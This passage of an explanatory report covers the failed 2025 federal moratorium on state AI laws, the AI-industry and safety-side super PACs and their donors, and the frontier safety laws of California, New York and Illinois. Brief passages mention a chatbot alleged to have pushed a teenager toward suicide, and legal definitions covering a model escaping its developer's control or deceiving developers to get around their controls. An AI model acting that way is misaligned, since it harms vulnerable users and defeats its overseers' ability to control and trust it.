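Parents of children who had died after online harms also wrote to Congress. One was Megan Garcia, who had sued the maker of a chatbot that she says pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself. She wrote that the moratorium would give companies "a license to develop and market dangerous products with impunity". Obernolte replied that states could still use their general consumer protection laws. The text did preserve those laws, but not rules written specifically for chatbots, which states adopt because it is often unclear how older laws apply.

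The federalism objection was partly constitutional. In a law-journal study, Hung (2026) examined the House provision under the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers not given to the federal government, and under the doctrine that Congress may not commandeer state governments. Hung favours letting states experiment alongside federal rules. A bare moratorium also conflicted with the Supreme Court holding described earlier, that Congress cannot forbid states to legislate without regulating the companies itself. The Senate's funding condition might have avoided this problem, since Congress can attach conditions to grants.

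Alvarez argued that the ban would even have stopped legislatures from deciding how their own judges use AI. This was probably an overstatement. Haykel thought that laws on a state's own use of AI would mostly survive, because they do not regulate systems in interstate commerce.

The two sides also disagreed about how state laws affect the chances of a federal law. Obernolte blamed state legislators for the failure of a federal privacy law. He said they felt "a creative ownership over their frameworks" and would obstruct federal AI rules in the same way, so Congress had to stop them first. Alvarez answered that technology companies had opposed the federal privacy bills, and that conflicts among states often push Congress to act. Her view fits the history of car emissions better, although Obernolte may be right that state officials defend laws they have already passed. A moratorium would have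 removed that resistance, but for ten years the industry would also have had little reason to accept federal requirements.

### How the deal collapsed

By late June, the industry's allies in the Senate were losing Republican support. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the governor of Arkansas and once Trump's press secretary, led a letter against the provision, and most Republican governors signed it. The news report *Senate drops ai moratorium budget bill* reported that 17 governors and 37 state attorneys general had written to the majority leader, John Thune, to oppose it, as had several Republican senators, including Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Marsha Blackburn. Opponents outside government ranged from the Teamsters union and the civil rights group NAACP to the National Association of Evangelicals, according to CalMatters (2025).

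Blackburn mattered most, because she was willing to negotiate. She represents Tennessee, whose music industry had championed the ELVIS Act. In May she had said that Congress should not call for a moratorium until it had passed its own preemptive rules. On the weekend of 28 and 29 June, she and Cruz agreed on a five-year version that exempted laws on child safety and on artists' voices and likenesses. Cruz said Trump had called it "a terrific agreement". Critics replied that the exemptions would not protect laws that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems.

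On Monday evening, 30 June, Blackburn abandoned the deal. She said in a statement that the provision could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives" (Hendrix, 2025, *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*). She proposed removing the whole section, together with Democrats Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey and Republican Susan Collins. Cruz withdrew the compromise, and after 4 a.m. on Tuesday the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the section.

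The ban that senators struck would have lasted ten years, because Cruz withdrew the five-year version before they could adopt it. Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025) and Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now* both describe five years as a proposal that failed before the vote. Cantwell's announcement, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, also gives the length as ten years. However, CalMatters reported that senators had already cut the ban to five years, and Bloomberg Law also called it a five-year ban.

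### Why the vote was so lopsided

The final vote makes the Senate look far more united than it had been the day before. Republicans held 53 seats, and removing the provision took a simple majority. If all 47 Democrats voted to remove it, they needed four Republicans, and they had Hawley, Paul, Collins and Blackburn. Without Blackburn the vote would have been 50–50, and the amendment would have failed. Other Republicans might have defected too, so this is a rough estimate. But it suggests that the five-year version was close to passing, though not as "easily" as Cruz claimed afterwards.

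Once Blackburn had backed out, Republicans who liked the moratorium had nothing to gain by defending it. A vote to keep it would have failed and put them on record against their own governors, during a long night of votes on a tax bill they wanted to finish. Cruz himself urged colleagues to remove the section and voted to do so. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote to keep it, but he opposed the wider budget bill, so his vote is not clear evidence that he supported the moratorium.

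Several of the 99 senators also favoured some form of preemption. Blackburn said states should remain free to act until Congress passed preemptive laws on children's safety and online privacy. Cantwell said the vote would let senators work together on a federal AI framework. Alvarez, who opposed the moratorium, concluded that it failed because of how its drafters had reworked it to fit the reconciliation rules, not because nearly every senator opposed overriding state AI laws.

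The vote is better evidence about a ban that offered nothing in return. Republican governors and attorneys general had fought the ban openly, and no senator who supported it would defend it in a recorded vote. Outside reconciliation, supporters would also need 60 votes, which would require some Democrats. Republican leaders tried again that November, this time to attach preemption to the annual defence bill.

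## August 2025 onwards: the AI super PACs, their donors and their structure

In late August 2025, eight weeks after the Senate voted to drop the moratorium, some of the moratorium's supporters launched Leading the Future, a super PAC network that promised $100 million to help politicians friendly to the AI industry and oppose those who were not. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million*, reported that the network hoped to match the success of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC.

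### What the crypto industry did in 2024

Fairshake raised its money early and was open about how much it had. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes how the super PAC then used the money to punish candidates who opposed the rules its donors wanted and to support allies, or possible allies, in both parties. Any member of Congress could foresee that voting against the industry might lead Fairshake to spend against them.

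The crypto industry spent over $130 million through super PACs in 2024, according to NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms*. About half went to four Senate contests, including those in Ohio, Michigan and Arizona. The Ohio money helped the Republican Bernie Moreno unseat Sherrod Brown, a Democrat who was sceptical of crypto. In Michigan and Arizona, the industry supported the Democrats Elissa Slotkin and Ruben Gallego, who both won. Fairshake spent another $10 million against Katie Porter, a Democrat in California's Senate primary. Its advertisements rarely mentioned cryptocurrency, because few voters cared about it, and focused on issues more likely to sway them.

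In July 2025, President Trump signed the GENIUS Act, the first major federal crypto law. It requires issuers of stablecoins to hold reserves. Stablecoins are digital tokens that their issuers promise to redeem at a fixed value, usually one dollar. The law gave the crypto industry federal rules it could accept, which is what Leading the Future says it wants for AI.

It is hard to say how much of this the money caused. Porter finished third in her primary, far behind the two leaders, and would probably have lost anyway. Brown lost by less than four points in a state that Trump won by eleven, so the spending may have mattered there, but Ohio had been moving away from Democrats for years. The spending most plausibly changed the result in Michigan, where Slotkin won by about a third of a point. She and Gallego both voted for the stablecoin law, but it passed the Senate by 68 votes to 30 and would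 have passed without them. Their Republican opponents would probably have voted for it too. If the money affected the law, it was mainly by worrying senators whom nobody had yet spent against. Trump also supported the bill, and his influence can't be separated from Fairshake's using the filings.

The method may also suit crypto better than AI. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who co-founded the rival network Public First, told NOTUS (2026) that AI is a technology "everyone has a view on", so its companies could not count on a complacent public. He has an interest in saying so, but polls support his view. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of Americans wanted AI safety even if it meant slower development.

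### Leading the Future and its arms

Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that had campaigned against SB 1047, was one of Fairshake's largest donors and became one of the first backers of Leading the Future. Josh Vlasto, who runs Leading the Future with Zac Moffatt, is also a spokesman and media strategist for Fairshake. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #62* also places Moffatt at Fairshake, but Quiroz-Gutierrez mentions only Vlasto in that connection.

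Vlasto and Moffatt come from opposite parties. Vlasto was press secretary to Chuck Schumer, now the Democratic leader in the Senate, and chief of staff to Andrew Cuomo when Cuomo was governor of New York. Moffatt worked on Mitt Romney's presidential campaign and heads Targeted Victory, a consulting firm whose clients include the Republican National Committee.

The main super PAC registered on 15 August 2025. It collects large gifts and passes them to its two arms, American Mission for Republican races and Think Big for Democratic ones, which buy the advertisements. By late April 2026 it had not reported buying any advertisements itself. The two arms' mission statements are virtually identical except that each names a different party. A voter in a Democratic primary who looks up Think Big will therefore find a group that supports Democrats, and will have to look further to learn that the same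 donors also help Republicans.

The network also spends on state races. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that in the first quarter of 2026, the main super PAC gave $5 million to each party arm and $3 million to a state committee, American Mission Florida. That committee supported Byron Donalds, a Republican congressman running for governor.

Build American AI, a 501(c)(4) group, runs the network's issue advertising. It started in October 2025 with plans to spend at least $10 million by the spring, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). Such a group can praise or criticise a candidate's record on AI without naming its donors, as long as it avoids phrases like "vote for" or "defeat". Build American AI also funded a campaign that paid social media influencers to present Chinese AI as a threat,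 and in June 2026 it admitted that an outside contractor had run anonymous accounts on X for it.

When the network endorsed three Democrats in May 2026, Vlasto described the goal as "a strong and smart national regulatory framework for AI," according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). NOTUS calls this kind of phrase an industry euphemism for blocking state laws. That was a fair description in 2025, when the network spent $10 million on a campaign for federal preemption. A year later its position was less clear, because it had endorsed the RAISE Act and an Illinois frontier bill, SB 315.

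### How much the network raised

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna each gave the super PACs $12.5 million in 2025. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $12.5 million each that year and another $12.5 million each by the end of April 2026. Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, gave $100,000. The investor Ron Conway gave $500,000 to Think Big, and a company linked to Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data firm Palantir, gave $250,000 to American Mission.

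These sums total $75.85 million, almost exactly the July 2026 figure for the three super PACs on Citation Needed, a tracker built on federal filings. The Brockmans, Andreessen and Horowitz supplied about 99% of the total.

Some sources give much larger totals. The highest, over $140 million, appears in Blaze Media's *The divisive issue that could decide the midterms* (2026). That article is unreliable, as it lists Alex Bores, the network's main target, among the candidates the network supports. The Washington Times gives the same figure in a profile taken from Wikipedia.

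| Total | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $50.3 million | Gifts to the main super PAC in 2025, from its federal filing |
| About $76 million | Gifts to the three super PACs up to mid-2026, with transfers between them counted once |
| $125 million | The network's own figure for 2025, including its nonprofit |
| Over $140 million | The $125 million plus gifts announced by April 2026 |

The two larger figures probably include pledges. The network said it had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 and had $70 million left at the end of the year, which implies that it had spent about $55 million. But the super PACs had spent little more than $1 million. Either Build American AI spent more than $50 million in a few months, several times the cost of its known campaign, or the network had not yet received some of the $125 million.

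The $140 million total also suggests that at least some of the $25 million Andreessen and Horowitz gave in early 2026 fulfilled earlier commitments, since the total would have reached $150 million if all of it had been additional. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), an advocacy group critical of large technology companies, noted in April that it was unclear whether the gifts were new or fulfilled earlier commitments.

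The main super PAC received hardly any new money that spring. It began the second quarter with about $51 million, gave $20 million to its two arms and ended with $31.5 million, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. In October, *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (Anastasakos, 2026) reported that Brockman had cancelled a planned gift of another $25 million. If the network had already counted that gift, its total includes $25 million it will not receive.

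### OpenAI and its president's gifts

Brockman's donations caused trouble inside OpenAI, where employees pressed the head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, at a tense meeting in May 2026 to explain the company's links to Leading the Future. In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), published on 1 June, OpenAI said that it had given nothing to any super PAC, candidate or campaign, that the Brockmans had acted "in a personal capacity", and that it neither directed the network nor had "visibility into their operations". It added that advocacy groups should not use astroturfing, the practice of disguising a paid campaign as a popular one.

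The filings list Brockman and his wife, not OpenAI, as donors to Leading the Future. The couple also gave a similarly large sum, $25 million, to the pro-Trump super PAC MAGA Inc. in 2025, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Really Doesn’t Like the Attention Its Co-Founder’s Political Donations Are Getting*.

OpenAI's claim of distance from Leading the Future is weaker. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reported that Lehane had advised on setting up the network, and that people in AI policy believed he had picked Vlasto to help run it. When Transformer asked, neither OpenAI nor the network denied this. Nathan Leamer, who heads Build American AI, had texted Transformer on 3 May that four entities funded his project and that "OpenAI is just one of them". He later wrote that the corporate funders "all have a say".

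Both organisations contradicted Leamer. Leading the Future said that none of its groups had received money from OpenAI and that Moffatt and Vlasto made every decision. OpenAI said that neither it nor the Brockmans had given to Build American AI, and that Lehane had offered advice when the network was being set up but was no longer involved. Leamer may have been speaking loosely about Brockman's gifts to the parent group, but outsiders cannot check which account is right because his organisation does not publish its donors. OpenAI's statement did not describe Lehane's part in the founding, which its employees would surely have wanted to know.

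### The complaint about hidden contractors

On 5 May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center (2026), a watchdog on money in politics, filed a complaint with the FEC accusing Think Big and American Mission of breaking campaign finance law by concealing whom they paid. Think Big had sent 96.8% of its spending, about $6.5 million, to Lantern Production Consultants, and American Mission had sent 94.4%, just over $4 million, to Summit Ridge Media Group.

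Both companies registered in Delaware on 30 October 2025 and gave rented mailboxes in Nevada as their addresses. Neither had a website. Outside the two super PACs, the complainants found only one client of either company, the network's own Florida committee. Think Big reported paying Lantern for polling, research, television and print advertising, direct mail, text messages and several kinds of consulting. The complainants argue that unnamed firms must have done this work and that the two companies merely passed on the money.

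Federal committees must name anyone they pay more than $200 in a year. Under a 1983 FEC opinion on Walter Mondale's presidential campaign, they usually need not list the subcontractors of a firm they hire. But that opinion assumed the firm was separate from the campaign, negotiated with it at arm's length and expected to have other clients. The complaint says Lantern and Summit Ridge meet none of these conditions. It cites the case of Woody Jenkins, a Senate candidate who paid for phone calls through his advertising firm because he did not want to be linked to the real contractor, which had ties to the white supremacist David Duke.

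This complaint is about contractors and does not allege that the super PACs hid their donors. Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* speculates that the contractors may have feared bad publicity for opposing AI regulation, or trouble with the party they usually work for because the network works with both parties. A super PAC may not coordinate with a campaign through a contractor they share, but outsiders cannot look for shared contractors if they do not know who the contractors are.

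The evidence that the companies are shells is strong but circumstantial, and the FEC may not get the four votes it needs to act on it. In 2022, three commissioners voted to dismiss a similar complaint about another super PAC because they believed a committee has to name subcontractors only when the firm it pays directly is a mere conduit. The FEC keeps open cases confidential. It does not appear to have published a ruling, and the two super PACs do not appear to have replied publicly.

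The complaint is less reliable on the donors. It says that the network's backers spent over $125 million, and the gifts it lists add up to that sum. But it counts $25 million each from Andreessen and Horowitz and then $50 million from their firm. The gifts in the filings total about $76 million, so the $50 million is almost certainly the same money listed twice. The complaint's total matches the network's own figure for 2025, but this must be a coincidence, since half of the two partners' money arrived in 2026.

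### Meta's committees for state races

Meta set up its own committees to focus on state politics. In September 2025, it gave $45 million to the American Technology Excellence Project, which can work in several states. That year it also put $20 million into Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California, which works only in that state. *Meta Funnels $65M Into California Super PACs to Boost Tech-Friendly Candidates* (Freeman, 2026) reports both sums, though its title wrongly describes all of the money as going to California.

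A Meta vice president runs the California committee. Brian Baker, a Republican strategist, leads the larger one with a Democratic consulting firm, according to Quartz (2025). In February 2026, Meta added two more, Forge the Future Project for Republicans and Making Our Tomorrow for Democrats (The Decoder, *Meta pours $65 million into state elections to back AI-friendly politicians*). The two new committees first spent money in Texas, where Meta is building three data centres, and on at least four Illinois legislative races.

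Meta told Fox Business that California's regulators could "stifle innovation" and "block AI progress" (*Meta launches California Super PAC to support pro-AI policy candidates*). State legislative races cost far less than congressional ones, so Meta's $65 million could reach a large share of the people who write state AI laws. The two original committees file with the IRS and the state of California, so Meta's money does not appear in totals based on FEC data.

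Meta's groups are the easiest in this contest to trace because Meta alone funds them and is named on the forms. The larger committee returned $22 million to Meta in July and August 2026, and the California committee returned $3 million, leaving $40 million. Meta called these refunds "adjustments" and would not explain them.

### Public First and its undisclosed donors

Some months after Leading the Future appeared, Carson and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, started Public First to protect politicians who support AI regulation. Carson told NOTUS that he did not want candidates to fear that "the Death Star is gonna show up" if they took up the subject. The network pledged $50 million for 2026.

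The Public First network copies the industry network's division by party, with Jobs and Democracy PAC for Democrats and Defending Our Values PAC for Republicans. A third super PAC, Public First, is bipartisan. The main difference is that the industry network's lead organisation is a super PAC, which has to name its donors, while the Public First network's is a nonprofit, Public First Action, which does not.

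Anthropic, its best-known donor, gave $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. In its July announcement, Anthropic (2026) wrote that neither gift could be used to influence the election of any candidate. In its February announcement, the company mentioned public education and AI safeguards but not this restriction, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) described the money that day as support for candidates.

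Public First Action can obey the restriction without much difficulty. On 30 June it announced that it had raised over $80 million, of which Anthropic had given only its first $20 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Some $60 million came from other donors, most of whom the public cannot identify. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* says that Anthropic supplied half of the $80 million, but it seems to compare the company's total in July with the group's total in June. Anthropic's share in June was about a quarter.

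The restriction matters less than it may seem, because if Anthropic pays for education and lobbying, other donors' money can go to campaigns. In the second quarter of 2026, Public First Action gave nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, which spent heavily to support Bores. The super PAC received another $3.3 million from its sister committee Public First, whose donors are on record. So about three-quarters of the money Jobs and Democracy PAC received from within the network that quarter could not be traced to its original donors.

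Anthropic's executives and employees also made unrestricted personal donations. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to the Public First super PAC. Employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave more than $2 million.

Public First does no better on disclosure by the standard that critics apply to Leading the Future. In June, the sources of about $60 million of Public First's money were not public. Leading the Future's network is said to have raised $140 million but reported $76 million in its filings, and part of the roughly $64 million difference may be unpaid pledges.

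Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC founded by Democratic organisers and funded by technology workers, is far smaller. It wants strict safety rules and protection for workers, and says it is resisting attempts by AI billionaires to buy elections. By the end of June it had received $741,778 towards a goal of $15 million, according to the Center for Political Accountability (2026), which tracks corporate political spending. Several OpenAI researchers gave $5,000 each, including Jason Wolfe, who works on making models behave as intended. OpenAI employees also gave about $220,000 directly to Bores, Wiener and one other candidate. These sums are small beside Brockman's $25 million, but they show that he did not speak for all of the company's staff.

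### What each side says it wants

Leading the Future presents its spending as a defence of jobs, economic growth and the American lead over China. Bores, its main target, called the planned $100 million "just a [venture capital] investment" by people who could make trillions from it. The watchdog Campaign Legal Center, in *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), accuses a few very rich industry donors, including Anthropic, of drowning out everyone else, and puts their combined giving before the midterms at over $180 million.

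The complaint to the FEC overstates the case when it says that the network wants to keep AI largely unregulated. The three Democrats the network endorsed in May 2026 had all said that AI needed regulation, and it supported two state safety laws that year. But it spent millions against Bores, who had written one of them. Build American AI supported the Illinois bill but criticised its requirement for outside audits of frontier models, fearing that the audits could become politicised or ineffective. Outside audits do more than any other part of such a law to stop companies from judging their own safety. Leading the Future seems willing to accept rules that require companies to publish information, but much less willing to accept outside checks of that information.

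The network's donors may also disagree about regulation. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill and proposed it, along with the RAISE Act and California's SB 53, as a model for federal law. Another group backed by Andreessen Horowitz opposed both the Illinois and New York measures. Transformer suggests that this disagreement is why the network praised some state laws while paying to elect candidates who oppose strict regulation.

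Critics say Anthropic is pushing rules that would benefit its own business. Anthropic denied this in February, writing that good regulation "means more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less" and that transparency rules should apply only to developers of the most powerful models.

The charge has some merit, because a company that already publishes safety plans and tests its models would spend less than its rivals to comply with a law requiring both. The tighter export controls on AI chips that Anthropic wants would also slow its Chinese competitors. But by July Anthropic was also asking Congress for mandatory outside evaluation, civil penalties and a government power to delay or block dangerous models. Such a law could stop Anthropic's own releases, so it is a poor way to gain an advantage unless the company expects always to pass the tests. Commercial interest and sincere concern could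 both lead the company to the same policy, and the donations do not show which matters more.

The two networks are closer on federal preemption of state AI laws than their advertisements suggest. According to Anthropic, Public First Action opposes overriding state laws "unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards", so it might accept a federal ceiling that was strict enough. Leading the Future wants a ceiling too, and the two mainly disagree over how much Congress should demand from frontier developers in return.

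## September 2025 to September 2026: the state frontier laws that passed, and the money spent in state capitals

California, New York and Illinois all enacted frontier safety laws within eleven months of Leading the Future's registration, though none is as strict as SB 1047. Lobbyists worked on all three bills, and AI companies put millions of dollars into state elections over the same period.

### California's SB 53

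Newsom signed SB 53, Wiener's successor to SB 1047, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

The law covers any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later modifications. Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The harm must come from the model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful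 human supervision, or escaping its developer's control.

The framework must cover ten subjects, including the security of unreleased model weights and the risks of models that a company uses only internally. Gluck (2026) notes in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, a chart for the Future of Privacy Forum, that neither state requires any particular test. A cautious company could therefore promise very little, but the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation of a promise it does make. This is close to what Anthropic proposed in July 2024, except that under SB 53 the quality of the plan does not count in deciding liability after a catastrophe.

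Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a short report on each new model. Large developers must include summaries of their risk assessments, and every three months they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who work on these risks from retaliation if they report a serious danger or a violation.

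The opponents were again mostly trade associations. The California Senate Rules Committee's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), an analysis for senators, lists CCIA and the Business Software Alliance alongside CalChamber and others from the 2024 campaign, but no frontier developer under its own name. Anthropic, the only major AI company to support the bill publicly, spent $200,000 on lobbying over it, according to a San Francisco Public Press investigation (2026). The Senate passed an earlier version 37 to 0 in May, and the Assembly passed the final one 45 to 7 on 12 September.

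A week before that vote, legislators rewrote much of the bill. The Senate analysis still quotes Wiener's office as saying that the Attorney General could change which developers the law covers, but under the final text the Department of Technology can only recommend changes. According to the San Francisco Public Press, late amendments also cut the fines, narrowed the whistleblower protections and removed outside audits. Its reporter requested documents about contacts with the industry, but Wiener did not respond, and legislative officials refused, citing an exemption for lawmakers' correspondence. The public therefore can't tell who asked for which change.

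Newsom had criticized SB 1047 for ignoring smaller models, but SB 53 exempts developers with revenue below a set threshold from most of its duties, however large their models. The findings in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledge that smaller companies' models may one day pose a catastrophic risk, but leave the problem to later legislation. Newsom still presented the law as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

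The Department of Justice estimated that it would need eight staff and about $2 million a year to carry out the law. It said it could not absorb the cost, but the bill gave it no money.

### The RAISE Act before and after the governor's changes

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before California enacted SB 53. Its sponsors, Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, had written a bill much closer to SB 1047 than SB 53 was, with a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

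The New York bill had already lost three provisions by the time it passed, two months before Leading the Future was formed. An earlier draft published by the State Senate required an independent audit every year, protected whistleblowers and made companies write a safety protocol before they trained their first model of this size.

New York governors can negotiate changes to a bill that has already passed, and sign it on the understanding that the legislature will enact those changes later. On 9 December, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the bill's entire text with that of SB 53, almost word for word, as Lapowsky reported in Transformer. After ten days of negotiation, she signed the original bill on condition that legislators amend it. She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

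The table compares the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as passed in June, with the Senate's amending bill (2026). Distillation, in the first row, means training a smaller model on a larger one or its output.

| Provision | Passed in June 2025 | As amended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Those that had spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models, including models distilled from one for over $5 million | Those with over $500 million in revenue, plus lighter duties for anyone above 10^26 operations |
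| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban |
| Precautions | "Appropriate safeguards" against unreasonable risk | Whatever the company's own published framework promises |
| Tests | Records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat them | Published summaries |
| Theft of model weights | Reportable if it shows an increased risk of critical harm | Reportable if it causes death or injury |
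| Deadline for reports | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger |
| Risks from internal use | No separate report | Summary to the state every three months |
| Harm that counts | 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion |
| Oversight | Attorney General and homeland security division | New office in the Department of Financial Services, paid for by large developers |
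| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Court orders | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Start | 90 days after becoming law | 1 January 2027 |

Gluck's chart includes court orders among the remedies in the amended law, but the Senate's text provides only for civil penalties.

The amended version is stricter in a few places. It covers smaller disasters and the internal use of models, and it requires large developers to register with the state and disclose their main owners. The new office can also write regulations and may consider requiring further reports. A future governor could use that power to strengthen the law without returning to the legislature.

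City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) credits Bores and Gounardes with using the December negotiations to restore the 72-hour deadline, create the office and require companies to describe "in detail" how they "handle" risks. Hochul had proposed "approach", the word in California's law, instead of "handle". Gounardes called the result "the strongest law in the country". His claim was plausible because SB 53 was the only other such law, though New York's has no whistleblower protection.

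The losses are much larger when the amended law is compared with the June text. If a thief copied the weights of a model that can give expert help with biological weapons, the June bill would have required the developer to tell the state within 72 hours. The amended law requires a report only after the theft has led to someone's death or injury, when a warning is of little use.

The new rule requires reports only after harm, with one exception that Lapowsky and the San Francisco Public Press both omit. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, if the deception materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. The quarterly summaries may also give some warning.

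The new threshold changes which companies avoid full coverage. A start-up that spends hundreds of millions of dollars of investors' money on training but sells little would have been fully covered in June, and now only has to publish basic facts and report incidents. One of Lapowsky's sources said "They just let China off the hook" by deleting the distillation clause, which was meant to reach companies like China's DeepSeek.

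The maximum fines fell by 90% from the June amounts of $10 million and $30 million, which equal SB 1047's maximum fines for a model that cost $100 million to train. The new maximum for a first violation is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

### Did late lobbying weaken the RAISE Act?

By August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator were backing a campaign for a veto of New York's RAISE Act (Bloomberg Law's *Venture Capitalists Lead Lobbying Against State AI Safety Bills* (2025)). NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress also asked for one (Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*). Alphabet and Meta concentrated their New York lobbying on bills of this kind (Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025)).

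The American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz supports, spent more than $300,000 against AI regulation in New York that year, Lapowsky reports. More than $100,000 of that went to digital advertisements in the weeks before Hochul's decision, alongside many text messages to voters. The same week as Hochul's proposal, the super PAC Think Big released its first advertisement against Bores, who was running for Congress. A source who had read the proposal told Lapowsky, "My gut reaction is that the super PAC scared her."

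Hochul was also raising money for her re-election. Dayen, the executive editor of The American Prospect, reported that she had benefited from recent fundraisers held by Tech:NYC, the city's technology lobby, and Ron Conway, an investor who backs Leading the Future. The bill's supporters had also raised nearly $250,000 for her at an event that Bores co-hosted in October. Dayen's sources suspected that she delayed acting on the bill to raise money from both sides.

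Hochul's spokesperson said that donations "have no impact on government decisions". Hochul wrote in her approval message that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025).

This explains some of her changes. The June bill used phrases such as "appropriate safeguards" and "unreasonable risk", and CalChamber had complained about similarly open terms in SB 1047. Replacing them with ten listed subjects made the duties more specific. It does not explain the lower fines, though, and the June bill's reference to theft of model weights was already specific. A wish to match California would account for both changes. Copying SB 53 was also practical for Hochul because the largest developers already had to comply with it, and Newsom had shown that a Democratic governor could sign it.

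Tech:NYC had also wanted a law closer to California's. But Lapowsky's sources said the lobby preferred some of the RAISE Act's language to SB 53's, and that Hochul went further than it had asked. That makes it less likely that she simply accepted one lobby's text. The companies and associations that had demanded a veto did not get one.

Gounardes told the San Francisco Public Press that he had felt "a lot of pressure from the VC community" while negotiating. His account and the timing make it likely that the campaign contributed to the changes. The super PAC's role is much less certain, because the evidence for it is an anonymous source's guess and an advertisement that appeared at the same time as the proposal. Some of the weakening also began in California, where legislators narrowed the reporting of stolen weights shortly before they passed SB 53. Hochul then copied that text into New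 York's law.

Tech:NYC welcomed the signed version and thanked Hochul for making New York a model of "responsible and balanced AI policy". One of Lapowsky's sources had thought Hochul's first proposal would differ little from a veto, since large developers were already subject to SB 53. The final law adds more to SB 53 than that, including a second attorney general who can sue and a much shorter deadline for reports.

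### Illinois brings back the outside audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois' SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Like the other two laws, it requires large developers to publish a safety framework. They must report incidents within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger, and face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law also creates confidential reporting channels for employees (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). Its new requirement is an annual independent audit for developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

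The Illinois bill passed the House unanimously, and only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it (Dougherty (2026), *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it, though OpenAI had argued in 2024 that states should leave frontier safety to Congress. In April 2026, Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told an Illinois Senate committee that the federal government was still well placed to lead, but that California, New York and Illinois could set "a de facto national direction of travel" with matching laws. Once California had a law, similar laws in other states added little burden for OpenAI and weakened the argument that states were creating a patchwork.

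TechNet's representative, Ninia Linero, objected to the audits in May, telling a committee that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. In December, CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, made a related point, that lawmakers must first define what an audit would measure (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The objection has some force if a company's framework is vague. But if the framework says the company will test every model before release for help with biological weapons, an auditor can check this without a national standard.

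A bigger limitation is that the auditor has little to judge. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, who helped shape the bill, said that a company could follow its framework exactly, pass the audit and still release something risky. SB 1047's auditor would have checked compliance with a law that banned unreasonably dangerous releases, but Illinois brought back the audit requirement without that ban.

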